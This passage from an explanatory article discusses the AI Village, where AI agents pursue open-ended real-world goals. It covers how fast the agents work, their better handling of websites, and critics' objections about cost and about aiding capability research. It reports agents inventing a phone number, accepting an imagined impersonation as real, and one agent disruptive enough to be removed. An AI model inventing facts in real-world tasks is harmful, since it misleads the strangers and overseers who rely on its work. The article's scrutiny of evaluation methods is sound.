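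These numbers measure only pace. Playing more matches doesn't mean playing better chess, and visitors to the museum's main page could see only six of its exhibits. Sonnet was also working from eight months of notes, which may have helped or hindered it. Still, Opus 4.5 was about twice as fast on two quite different goals, which would be a surprising coincidence if the models were equally capable.

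Tekofsky's comparison of GPT-5.2 with o3 suggests that some failures of early 2025 had faded by 2026. Binksmith wrote in June that AI Digest hadn't needed to remove a disruptive agent for many months, but by then the team usually kept the strongest models in a separate chat room, which weakens this evidence. The agents have improved more clearly at operating websites. In spring 2025 o1 spent six days failing to send a press release, whereas Opus 4.6 got through Apple's forms in under an hour.

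Inventing missing facts and losing track of old ones have lasted longer. In the App Store test, Opus 4.6 invented the phone number and lost track of the login details, although it worked alone and on a different scaffold from the Village's. In the Village, three agents accepted an imagined impersonation as real in August 2026. We don't know whether such mistakes have become rarer, because nobody has counted them per hour of work in either year. Newer agents also do more in an hour, so they could make fewer mistakes per action and still affect more people.

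### Objections about cost and capability research

When Daniel Kokotajlo made his donation in 2025, he guessed that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on the project. Critics replied that this would be 4% of a field he put at roughly $100 million, for a project that doesn't work directly on making AI safe. Some added that policymakers already had enough impressive demonstrations. AI Digest answered that few of these put current models together on open-ended goals in the real world.

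The objection is much stronger at $4 million than at the Village's costs. The Village cost about $10,000 a month in June 2026, or roughly $2,300 a week, before staff time. If every agent cost the same, ten week-long runs of a single agent would cost around $1,500. AI Digest could therefore afford to repeat some goals, at least those that don't involve strangers. Researchers would probably learn more from a few repeats than from adding another dozen agents to the chat.

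Critics also worry that the Village helps companies build more powerful AI. A good test of ability gives developers something to aim at, as the image-recognition contest ImageNet did in the 2010s. Kokotajlo accepted this as the main way the project could do harm. He pointed out that the same argument would count against METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. He also thought a better-informed public was worth the risk. One critic answered that the real danger is tests that developers can easily repeat.

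By that standard the Village is a poor training target, because it cannot be reset and seldom has a score. ReLiveGym would be better, because anyone can download its code, run it again and get an automatic grade. The changes that would make evidence from the Village more trustworthy would also make the Village more useful to developers as a training target. AI Digest could keep a repeatable version private and publish only the findings, but outsiders would then have to trust them. Kapoor and colleagues want logs released so that others can check.
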